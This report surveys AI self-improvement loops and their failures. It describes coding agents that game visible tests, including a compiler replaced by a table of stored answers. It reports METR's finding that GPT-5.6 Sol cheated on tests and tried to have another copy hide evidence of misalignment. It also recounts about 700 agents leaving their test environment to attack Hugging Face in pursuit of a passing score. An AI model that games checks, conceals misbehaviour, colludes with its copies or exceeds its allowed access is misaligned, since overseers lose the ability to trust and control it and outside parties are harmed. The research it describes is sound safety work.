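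All the copies start from the same weights, so they can share mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a newer safeguard, TTRL-Guard, meant to intervene before a wrong majority takes hold. The paper concludes that such methods reduce the problem but still tie the reward to the model's own answers.

Some researchers train the evaluator along with the model. The Self-Trained Verification method, for example, mainly trains the ability to check answers. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this escapes the circularity or only moves it. The difficulty is clear when a model writes tests for its own code. If it misreads "under 18" as including 18, its program and its test can contain the same mistake, and the program will pass.

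Checking some of the grades against correct answers may be a better use of limited human effort. On arithmetic, removing a random tenth of the false rewards improved accuracy by nine points. A company could expect to catch about a tenth of its false rewards by checking a random tenth of all rewarded answers, but only on tasks where someone can recognise a right answer.

### When the criterion itself is wrong

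A loop can also have the wrong goal even when its grades are accurate, a problem Chen and colleagues call "frame lock-in". For example, suppose a company trains its software agent to make programs run faster, and the tests measure speed accurately. If customers later care more about privacy, the agent will keep producing faster programs and its scores will keep rising.

Many of the other failures show up in measurements taken inside the loop, such as a drop in the variety of answers or a sudden jump in reward. When the goal is wrong, these measurements can all look normal, because they show how well training is working, not whether the goal is worth pursuing. Finding the problem takes information from outside the loop, such as customers' complaints.

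Direct evidence for frame lock-in is scattered. Chen and colleagues mention simulated physics experiments in which agents found the correct answer but defended an explanation that their own data contradicted. An evaluator that checked only the answer would have missed the faulty explanation. They also cite a study in which records of earlier failures helped agents progress faster but could keep a capable agent from trying a different approach.

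A bad criterion can keep affecting a self-improving system after it has been corrected. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites another and can also rewrite its own method of improvement. Roesner and Kohno gave the system tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates, which no recognised authority had vouched for. The system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean set of tasks.

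Letting a system revise its own criteria would not necessarily help. Pu and colleagues point out that its scores might rise because the measurement had changed. If a system scored 70% on its old test and 85% on a test it had rewritten, the gain could come from easier questions. Running the old and new versions of the system on the same outside test would show whether it did, but not whether the test still measured the right thing.

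A separate AI model could review the goal, but current models may be poor at this. Chen and colleagues cite SoundnessBench, which reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to an AI conference and compared models' verdicts with the human reviewers'. All twelve leading models tested were too optimistic about whether the proposals were sound. Even a model without this bias would judge only the proposals it was given, so it could miss a better question that nobody had proposed.

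## Experiments and incidents in which models exploit automatic tests

Unlike self-grading, an outside test doesn't depend on the model's own judgement, so the model can't raise its score just by becoming more confident or consistent. But the test is still a proxy, because it checks only part of what the designers want.

### Passing the tests and breaking the specification

Suppose the software company asks its agent for a function that finds the median of a list of numbers. According to the specification, the median of a list with an even length is the average of the two middle numbers. The agent writes this in Python:

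```python
def median(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[len(numbers) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the number at the middle position. The company tries it on [3, 1, 2], [5] and [9, 7, 8], and it correctly returns 2, 5 and 8. But for [1, 2, 3, 10], it returns 3 instead of the median, 2.5. The tests don't reveal the fault because every test list has an odd length.

A version that stored the three expected answers would also pass, although it would fail on almost any other list. Adding a list of four numbers to the tests would expose both versions, but the tests would still be incomplete. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost every proxy can be hacked.

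Stronger optimization makes any gap in the tests matter more, even if the agent is no more inclined to cheat. Suppose honest programs usually fail a few difficult tests, but one attempt in 500 finds a trick that passes them all. If a company keeps the best of 10 attempts, it has a 2% chance of selecting a program that cheats. The chance rises to 18% with 100 attempts and 86% with 1,000.

Training a model on programs selected by automatic tests would spread a trick that exploits those tests. If the trick began in about 1 in 500 attempts and each round of training doubled its odds, it would appear in about two-thirds of attempts after ten rounds. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which use benchmark scores to choose between altered versions of themselves, face the same selection pressure.

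### Hidden tests for long programs

SpecBench, which the company Weco AI released in May 2026, measures this gap on 30 programming tasks. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests, which the agent can run as often as it likes, check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables and whether it can group rows, but a hidden test might require both in one query. The specification already requires such combinations to work, and a reference program for each task passes both sets.

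The measure of reward hacking is a subtraction:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

The shortest task, a program that reads a common data format, takes about 1,500 lines of code. The longest, the core of an operating system, takes about 110,000. Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others. Some runs refined a single program step by step, while others explored several branches.

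Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden test results was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method.

The gap grew with the length of the program. On tasks under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. On tasks over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points: a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. However, length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

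Selecting programs by their test scores can favour ones that cheat. In one run, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. At one stage it had a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it had the higher visible score.

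Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the parts failed to work together. For this reason, one database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count both kinds of failure as reward hacking, but an honest programmer of limited skill would also do worse on the hidden tests, which are harder. They found that weaker models had larger gaps between visible and hidden test scores, which fits this explanation.

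The benchmark is therefore better evidence that visible tests overstate quality than that agents try to cheat. Either problem could be serious in a self-improvement loop, because a faulty training program can damage the next model whether or not an agent meant to cheat. Stronger models may narrow the gap on tasks of a given length, but companies are also likely to give them longer tasks.

### Better tests, more steps and self-criticism

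Adding visible tests for missing combinations of features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task and made little difference on several others. Better tests can direct an agent towards the right goal, but they don't give it the ability to reach that goal.

Even a large set of tests can omit a whole category of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had built a different compiler, 186,000 lines long, which passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs, such as one that gave three inputs to a function designed for two. The standard collection had not revealed this fault because it contained only valid programs.

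More time does not reliably solve the problem either. In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to speed up small pieces of code used in training neural networks. The agents could measure the speed of each piece alone, while a hidden evaluation measured the speed of a whole training run. The gap between success on the visible measure and on the hidden one was 26.4 points after 10 steps and 57.8 points after 100.

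Some of that gap may exist because small gains are hard to measure. If a piece of code accounts for 2% of a training run, doubling its speed shortens the run by only 1%, which random variation could easily hide. The agents would then have made a real improvement that was counted as reward hacking. This wouldn't explain why the gap doubled unless, in later steps, the agents made smaller gains or worked on less important code.

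The researchers also had each agent review its own work for signs of reward hacking whenever it reached a new best score. This reduced the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to 59.1% on the training code, but increased it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of scheduling and packing problems. A company would therefore need to test such a safeguard on each kind of task.

### Rise and collapse in self-training

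Training can also become unstable even when a test measures the right thing. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, June 2026) reports experiments on two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. The models wrote solutions to programming problems, and a code grader ran each solution against a set of tests and rewarded it only if it passed them all.

In the longest run, the larger model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Lin restarted training from saved versions of the model. After 20 more steps, the version from step 50 reached 81% again, while the version from step 150 ended at zero.

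This collapse wasn't reward hacking in the usual sense, because a model that had learned to fool the grader would have kept its high score. According to Lin, training first strengthened useful skills, then narrowed the model around a few patterns that had earned rewards, which damaged its broader ability to write code.

Lin did the 200-step run only once, but also trained models in chains of ten rounds, with 20 steps in each round, and repeated these chains several times. Within a round, the larger model's pass rate ended about 17 points below its peak on average. That figure probably exaggerates the fall, because each reading came from 16 attempts at one randomly chosen problem and so depended partly on that problem's difficulty. The highest of 20 such readings will usually be above the last, even if the model's ability hasn't changed.

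Lin compared several ways to limit the damage:

- Early stopping ends a round soon after the point where the previous round peaked, and passes on the best version of the model instead of the last.
- Memory between rounds uses the record of earlier rounds to decide whether to repeat, shorten or reject a training plan.
- GRPO, a different training rule, scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem.

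The table gives the average pass rate, in per cent, at the end of ten rounds.

| Method | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.9 | 11.8 |
| Memory between rounds | 9.5 | 13.8 |
| Early stopping | 8.2 | 22.2 |
| GRPO | 6.8 | 20.7 |
| GRPO with early stopping | – | 17.0 |

Memory helped the smaller model most, while early stopping and GRPO each nearly doubled the larger model's final score. Each average comes from only three to five chains. Combining GRPO with early stopping looks worse than either alone because one of its three chains fell to zero in the last round. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model, a common safeguard in this kind of training, didn't prevent collapse.

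The larger model scored 25% before any of this training, so even the best method left it slightly worse on average. These remedies reduced the losses but didn't produce lasting self-improvement.

The size of the losses varied by test. After five rounds of ordinary training, the larger model scored 12.3% on one set of Python problems and 41.5% on another. A model with 32 billion weights that received no extra training scored 37.7% on the first set and 34.2% on the second, so the gap doesn't seem to be explained by the first set being harder.

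Lin also warns that training on one score can cause hidden losses in other abilities, but the evidence is thin. Gains in Python carried over unevenly to C++, but without a C++ score from before training, this doesn't show a loss. The models solved almost none of the non-English problems under any training method, so those results can't show a loss either. The paper's figures for lost variety in the solutions are illustrative, not measured.

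Training can avoid collapse when rewards come from outside the model. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, models kept improving gradually when rewarded for matching the correct answers, but training collapsed when the reward was for matching the model's own most common answer. Still, Lin's results show why a company should keep earlier versions of a model and test them on problems outside the training loop.

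### From one kind of cheating to another

Reward hacking would be more worrying if a model that learned it on one task then misbehaved on others. Zhao and colleagues summarize several studies of how reward hacking spreads. Denison and colleagues (2024) showed that models can progress from simple forms of gaming to severe ones. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning exploited the software that ran their tests, and did the same on other kinds of task. In a benchmark by Thaman (2026), reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

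A small amount of cheating in the training data may be enough to start the process. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that when 1% of a model's training examples contained cheating, later reinforcement learning led to severe reward hacking. In the software company's first round, 1% would be 30 of the 3,000 repairs that passed.

Filtering out the cheating repairs would help, but the filter would probably miss some. Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could detect reward hacking in records of coding work, and GPT-5.2 caught only 63% of it. A filter with that detection rate would leave about 11 of the 30 cheating repairs in the training data. In a self-improvement loop, the next model would learn from those 11 and then write the next batch of repairs.

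These results concern cheating that leads to more cheating, not whether reward hacking also makes a model deceive people or resist oversight. Finding those behaviors in a model that reward hacks doesn't show that the reward hacking caused them. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one could earn rewards by cheating, and then compare them on unrelated tasks.

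In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour. The incidents OpenAI disclosed to METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. The cheating and the concealment may have had the same cause or separate ones.

### When cheating corrupts the measurement

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

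METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. It defined cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The result then depended on how METR counted the cheating:

- When cheating counted as failure, METR's usual rule, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
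- When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- When cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours.

How the company counts cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person a day. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the company ignores those five attempts. The model's time horizon is probably less than a day under the first rule and probably more under the other two.

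Each of the three rules can bias the results. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for finding a fault in the test. Discarding the attempts removes evidence, and in this case it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. OpenAI supplied some of those benchmark scores and could review METR's report before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

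Cheating on this scale makes it hard to tell how fast AI is improving. If time horizons doubled every six months, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours would equal more than two years of progress. A company could badly misjudge how closely people needed to supervise a new model, or whether the model was ready to help build its successor.

GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could also catch more dangerous behaviour. A fall in detected cheating in the next model would be harder to interpret, because that model might cheat less or might have learned to avoid detection.

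### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a passing score. They were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in which each had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. For many of them, the task was unintentionally impossible because the weakness couldn't be used to break in. Unable to pass honestly, these agents began looking for ways to cheat.

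OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many agents were already confident that their task had no solution, so they wanted to find out how to make the scorer pass them anyway. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended weakness. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined in because they expected it to help the group.

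The evidence for this motive comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully explain why they acted. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed with the company on seven questions to answer, and OpenAI set the period they could examine. Because they had more than a thousand very long records, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

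The incident shows that agents can cause serious harm outside a test while trying to pass it, without anyone telling them to. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, 700 joined the attack. That isn't a useful rate for ordinary work, because many of the tasks were broken and the agents influenced one another's decisions to join.

The incident also doesn't show that self-improvement, or training on automatic tests, caused the behaviour, because Wijk and colleagues didn't compare these agents with others trained differently. Anthropic's newer audit exercise, in which a hacking task has no permitted solution, could help separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of a particular model.

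Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Companies could also check that each task is solvable and give agents credit for reporting any that aren't. Some broken tasks would probably still get through. If a company ran 10,000 tasks and 1% of them were impossible, 100 agents would have no honest way to pass.

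## Experiments on self-play

A model stops learning from a fixed set of problems once it can solve them all. In self-play, the system keeps producing new opponents or tasks for itself, so the supply doesn't run out. Self-play had its greatest successes in board games, and researchers now use it to train language models.

### Why it works in board games

In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing only against itself. KataGo, an open-source Go program published in 2019, learns in much the same way:

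1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning.
2. The program searches ahead from those suggestions, which usually turns up better moves.
3. It plays a whole game against itself in this way.
4. Training shifts the network's suggestions towards the moves the search preferred, and its estimates towards the actual results.

The next search then starts from a better network, so it can find better moves again.

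A program that plays against a copy of itself always has an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who loses all 100 games to a master can't tell from the results whether a change of approach helped. But even a small improvement brings extra wins against an equal. The opponent gets stronger as the program does, so the games never become too easy.

The rules of Go also provide a perfect evaluator. A computer can apply them to any finished game with very little computation. Winning is exactly what the designers want, so the program can't raise its score by exploiting a gap between the proxy and the goal, the way the coding agents did with their visible tests.

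### Going round in circles

A system can keep beating its previous version without making overall progress. Suppose the first version of a rock-paper-scissors program always plays rock. The second, trained to beat it, always plays paper. The third always plays scissors and the fourth always plays rock, so the fourth version is identical to the first even though each version wins every game against the one before it.

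Elo ratings can keep rising even when a program trained by self-play is only cycling through the same strategies. If each version wins 75% of its games against the previous one, the Elo system rates it about 190 points higher. Ratings based only on those games would show a gain of about 1,900 points after ten rounds.

Training against a mixture of all earlier versions can help. In rock-paper-scissors, that mixture approaches playing each move one-third of the time, which no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably reach an unexploitable strategy. They also cite an argument that real games become less like rock-paper-scissors as players get stronger, so a program as good as KataGo should rarely lose to a weak opponent. They tested this by training an opponent to beat KataGo.

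### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

A program that trains against itself learns only from positions that arise in its own play. If it misjudges an unusual formation, its opponent makes the same error and does not exploit it. The error then doesn't decide any games, so training never corrects it.

Wang and colleagues looked for mistakes of this kind in KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. Their attacker started from random play and trained against progressively stronger fixed versions of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. It could query KataGo's network to find out what KataGo would play in any position, but it had no access to the weights.

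The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second attacker against this defended version. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

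The second attacker won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a level of search that makes it much stronger than the best human players. More search reduced KataGo's losses, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs, yet it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. These results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

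Other programs had the same flaw. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. People could use the attack more flexibly than the program did. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players repeated the attack against several more programs.

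Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. Years of strong results against ordinary opponents had not revealed it.

### Attempts to repair the flaw

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with the ring attack under way as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after further training against the retrained KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, using a slightly different ring.

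Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- They attacked later versions of KataGo that had practised on known attack positions for much longer.
- They ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it.
- They built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's network design was to blame.

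New attackers beat all three.

| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attacks | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known attacks | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
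| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network design | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented it from recapturing. Training this attacker took 6% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

After the nine rounds, the final defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier attackers, and the newly trained attacker hardly ever won once the defender searched more deeply. But each defence worked mainly against attacks already seen. KataGo seemed to learn each ring separately, although people can hardly tell the rings apart and defend against all of them equally easily.

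Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues concluded that KataGo's network design wasn't the cause. They suspect self-play, since a program has little incentive to explore when its opponent reasons the same way. They haven't ruled out a more general weakness of neural networks, and they didn't train an equally strong program without self-play for comparison.

A complete defence may still be possible. Learning to resist any one known attack takes relatively little computing power, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect against them all. Building that collection is difficult because attacks are much harder to find. In the nine-round experiment, finding them took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Both teams also suggest training against a population of varied opponents, as DeepMind did for the video game StarCraft,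 but neither tested this on Go.

The experiments show that a perfect evaluator doesn't guarantee a sound system. The rules of Go scored all of KataGo's training games correctly, but the choice of games caused the failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go may be unusually vulnerable.

### Language models that set their own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train a single language model both to set problems and to solve them. To set a problem, the model writes a short program with a sample input. A computer runs the program to find the output, then turns the result into a puzzle for the model to solve.

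Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so the input [1, 4] gives 10. The model can face three kinds of puzzle:

- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output 10, find an input that produces it. Any correct input counts, such as [5] or [2, 3].
- Given several inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. The computer checks it on further examples that the model hasn't seen.

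The computer rejected programs that crashed, used certain risky software packages or gave different outputs when run twice. Training began with one program, which returned its input unchanged. The researchers supplied no other problems or answers, although the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code.

The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. It is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed. If the solver has a probability p of success and makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is:

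average reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

The second term removes the reward for puzzles the solver fails on every attempt. With eight attempts, the average reward is 0.10 for a puzzle the solver gets right 90% of the time, 0.50 at 50% and 0.29 at 5%. It peaks at 0.65 when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time. As the solver improves, old puzzles earn less, so the proposer has to find harder ones. The reward therefore keeps the difficulty matched to the solver's ability, as an equally matched opponent does in Go.

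### What the models gained

The table shows average scores, in per cent, on standard coding and mathematics tests before and after this training.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

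The largest gains were in mathematics, although the models had practised only on programs. Averaged over mathematics and coding, the 7-billion-weight coding model scored 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-chosen problems. Among the coding models, larger ones gained more overall. On tests similar to the practice puzzles, the smallest seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the other two kept improving.

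Other results in the paper suggest a more modest view of self-play. It raised the overall score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights from 39.8% to 46.8%. The developer's instruction-trained version scored 46.7%, so self-play improved the model about as much as conventional training did. Llama gained less from self-play than from an existing method that used human-chosen problems.

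Learning to set better problems also contributed little. The general-purpose model still reached 45.4% when the researchers trained it only to solve problems, not to set them. Most of the gain therefore came from practising on puzzles with computer-checked answers.

The tests used one answer per problem, so they can't show whether the model learned new skills or became more reliable at old ones. The same uncertainty applies to self-grading. Some of the tests are also small. On one competition with 30 problems, the 7-billion-weight coding model went from solving two (6.7%) to solving six (20%).

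### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of its training, Llama wrote in its reasoning that it wanted a "ludicrous and convoluted" function that would be extremely hard to work out, and that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao, Wu and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They report several worrying passages from this model and conclude that self-play still needs human oversight.

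The passage is weak evidence that the model had acquired a hostile aim. The model was instructed to write difficult puzzles, described as an IQ test, for a "test subject", and it earned more reward when the solver often failed. Wanting to outsmart the reader is a natural, if exaggerated, description of that task. Comparing the model with its version from before self-play would help show whether the training made such language more common.

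The episode does reveal a gap in the training loop. The computer checked whether programs ran and answers were right, but the reward did not depend on whether the model's reasoning was hostile to people. Scores could have kept rising even if training had gradually made that reasoning more hostile.

### When no computer checks the answers

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to problems whose answers are not checked by running a program. It separately trains two copies of a model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger earns rewards for writing problems near the limit of the Solver's ability, and the Solver earns rewards for solving them. The method treats the majority answer among the Solver's attempts as correct.

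Huang, Yu and colleagues found that a model with 4 billion weights gained 6.5 points on mathematics tests and 7.5 on tests of general reasoning. After three rounds, general-reasoning scores also rose by 3.8 points for a model with 8 billion weights and 3.7 for one with 3 billion.

But the Solver's majority vote became less accurate as the problems got harder. According to VentureBeat, 79% of the majority answers were right in the first round, and the share then fell. This is hard to avoid because the design favors problems near the limit of the Solver's ability, where its vote is less reliable. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, the computer can still find a harder program's output by running it.

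### Curricula that narrow

Early gains from systems like R-Zero often fade as self-play continues, according to *R-Diverse*, a paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026. The paper attributes this to a "diversity illusion", in which the problems look varied but repeat the same underlying patterns.

In the first, the system checks for variety only within each batch of problems. The Challenger might focus on percentages in one round, triangles in the next and percentages again in the third. Each batch can pass the check while the curriculum repeats itself, much as the rock-paper-scissors program did.

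Problems generated through self-play can differ only on the surface. "A train travels 60 km in an hour" and "a tap fills 60 litres in an hour" share few words but can require the same calculation. Some measures of variety are therefore weak evidence that the problems exercise different skills. In Absolute Zero, the variety of the proposed programs rose during training, but one of the measures counted how many edits would turn one program into another. Convoluted code could raise that count without exercising a new skill. Zhao, Wu and colleagues found that the proposer's programs were on average slightly more convoluted than the solver's programs for the same tasks.

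Self-play can narrow the range of problems even with an exact checker. *CS224R Final Report*, a Stanford student project, used a number puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 7 + 5 − 2 = 24, and a simple program can check any answer. The learned proposer soon produced only hard problems of one kind, and the solver's accuracy fell steadily during training to 40.5%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training. The proposer's reward for variety was weak, and a stronger one might have prevented the narrowing. One student project is weak evidence, but the exact checker rules out grading errors as the cause.

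The diagnosis in *R-Diverse* implies that a system should compare new problems with those from every earlier round, based on the skill they require instead of their wording. Other researchers bring in material from outside the model. *Agent0* notes that a model's existing abilities usually limit the curriculum it creates for itself, and gives its agents tools so that they can set and solve more complex tasks.

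In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer and solver use a search engine. The proposer writes questions that take different numbers of steps to answer. "Where was the architect of this bridge born?" takes two, since the solver must first find the architect. The proposer's reward for simple questions falls as the solver improves, which pushes it towards questions that take more steps. Search lets the questions cover facts that neither the proposer nor the solver had learned. But a web page can be wrong or out of date, so the answers are less certain than the output of a program.

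### Where the rules are strict enough

Self-play carries over best to tasks where a computer can check any result and a correct result is what people want. Formal mathematics comes closest to Go because a proof checker can accept or reject any proof. Zhao, Wu and colleagues cite Minimo, a 2024 system in which one agent proposes conjectures and another tries to prove them. But proof checking doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving, so such a loop could produce endless true but trivial statements.

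Programming is only partly suited to self-play. Running a program can check the answers to Absolute Zero's puzzles, but it can't establish whether the program is secure or does what a customer needs. On fuzzy tasks, such as judging whether a system is safe, two copies of a model can only compare their answers with each other.

Some tasks in AI research have strict rules for judging success, and others don't. An agent could give itself training code to speed up, and a computer could time each version and compare the outputs. The agent could not use this method to decide which abilities the next model should have. Even on tasks with strict rules, a company would need separately trained attackers to look for weaknesses, because a system that trains against itself can have the same blind spots as all its opponents.

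## Experiments on automated search for model designs and training methods

In self-play, people still choose the neural network's structure and training method. Researchers have tried to automate those choices too, first with purpose-built search programs and more recently with language models that write code.

### The three parts of an architecture search

Neural architecture search is older than today's language models. *Meta-Learning of NAS for Few-shot Learning in Medical Image Applications* (2022) sorts its methods by three parts:

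- The search space is the set of designs that the program may consider.
- The search strategy chooses which design to try next. An evolutionary strategy, for example, makes small changes to the best designs so far.
- The evaluation strategy estimates how good each design is.

Evaluating candidate designs can take enormous computing power. The earliest methods trained every candidate in full, and *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) reports that the searches behind two leading designs took the equivalent of 2,000 and 3,150 days on a single graphics chip. Later methods stop training early, or avoid separate training by having all the candidates share one set of weights. Both shortcuts use a proxy for how well the finished network would perform.

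### How DARTS chooses a design

DARTS reduced the computing needed for a search to a few days on one chip. It searches for a good small block, called a cell, and builds the network by stacking copies of it. In the image-recognition version, a cell has 14 possible connections and eight candidate operations for each. Some operations detect local patterns, while others average neighbouring values or pass their input on unchanged. There are 8^14, or about 4.4 trillion, ways to choose one operation for every connection.

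Instead of testing cells one at a time, DARTS puts all eight operations on every connection and blends their outputs. Each operation has a score, α, and a softmax formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of an operation = exp(its α) / (sum of exp(α) over all the operations)

If three operations score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. A small change in a score makes a small change in the shares, so DARTS can adjust the scores by the same gradual method that trains a network's weights. It alternates between two steps:

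1. Change the scores to reduce the error on validation data, which are examples kept out of weight training.
2. Change the weights to reduce the error on the training data.

When the search ends, DARTS keeps the two strongest connections into each point of the cell, with the top-scoring operation on each. The resulting network then trains from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it misclassified 2.76% of the test images. Liu and colleagues describe this as competitive with an evolutionary search that used about a thousand times as much computing power.

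### Connections that compute nothing

One of the operations is a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. A few skip connections can help a network, but DARTS sometimes fills a cell with them and leaves almost no operations that compute anything. This is likely because a skip connection works from the start, while a pattern-detecting operation has to learn its weights before it becomes useful. As the skip connection's share rises, the other operations have less influence on the output and less chance to become useful.

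*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) reports this failure in search spaces that should have been easier than the original. In three of them, DARTS selected skip connections almost everywhere. In a fourth, it could select only a useful operation or random noise, and it selected noise for five of eight connections. An early advantage for skip connections can't explain that result, because noise passes on nothing useful.

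In searches with DARTS, the validation error kept falling even as the resulting designs got worse. One experiment used a search space of only 81 designs, all tested in advance so that the best one was known. DARTS came close to the best design, then moved away from it after about 40 passes through the data.

Zela and colleagues traced much of the damage to the final step. If the operations on a connection have shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, keeping only the top one changes the network abruptly. This does little harm if the validation error varies gently with the scores, but if the error curves sharply, even a nearby design can be much worse.

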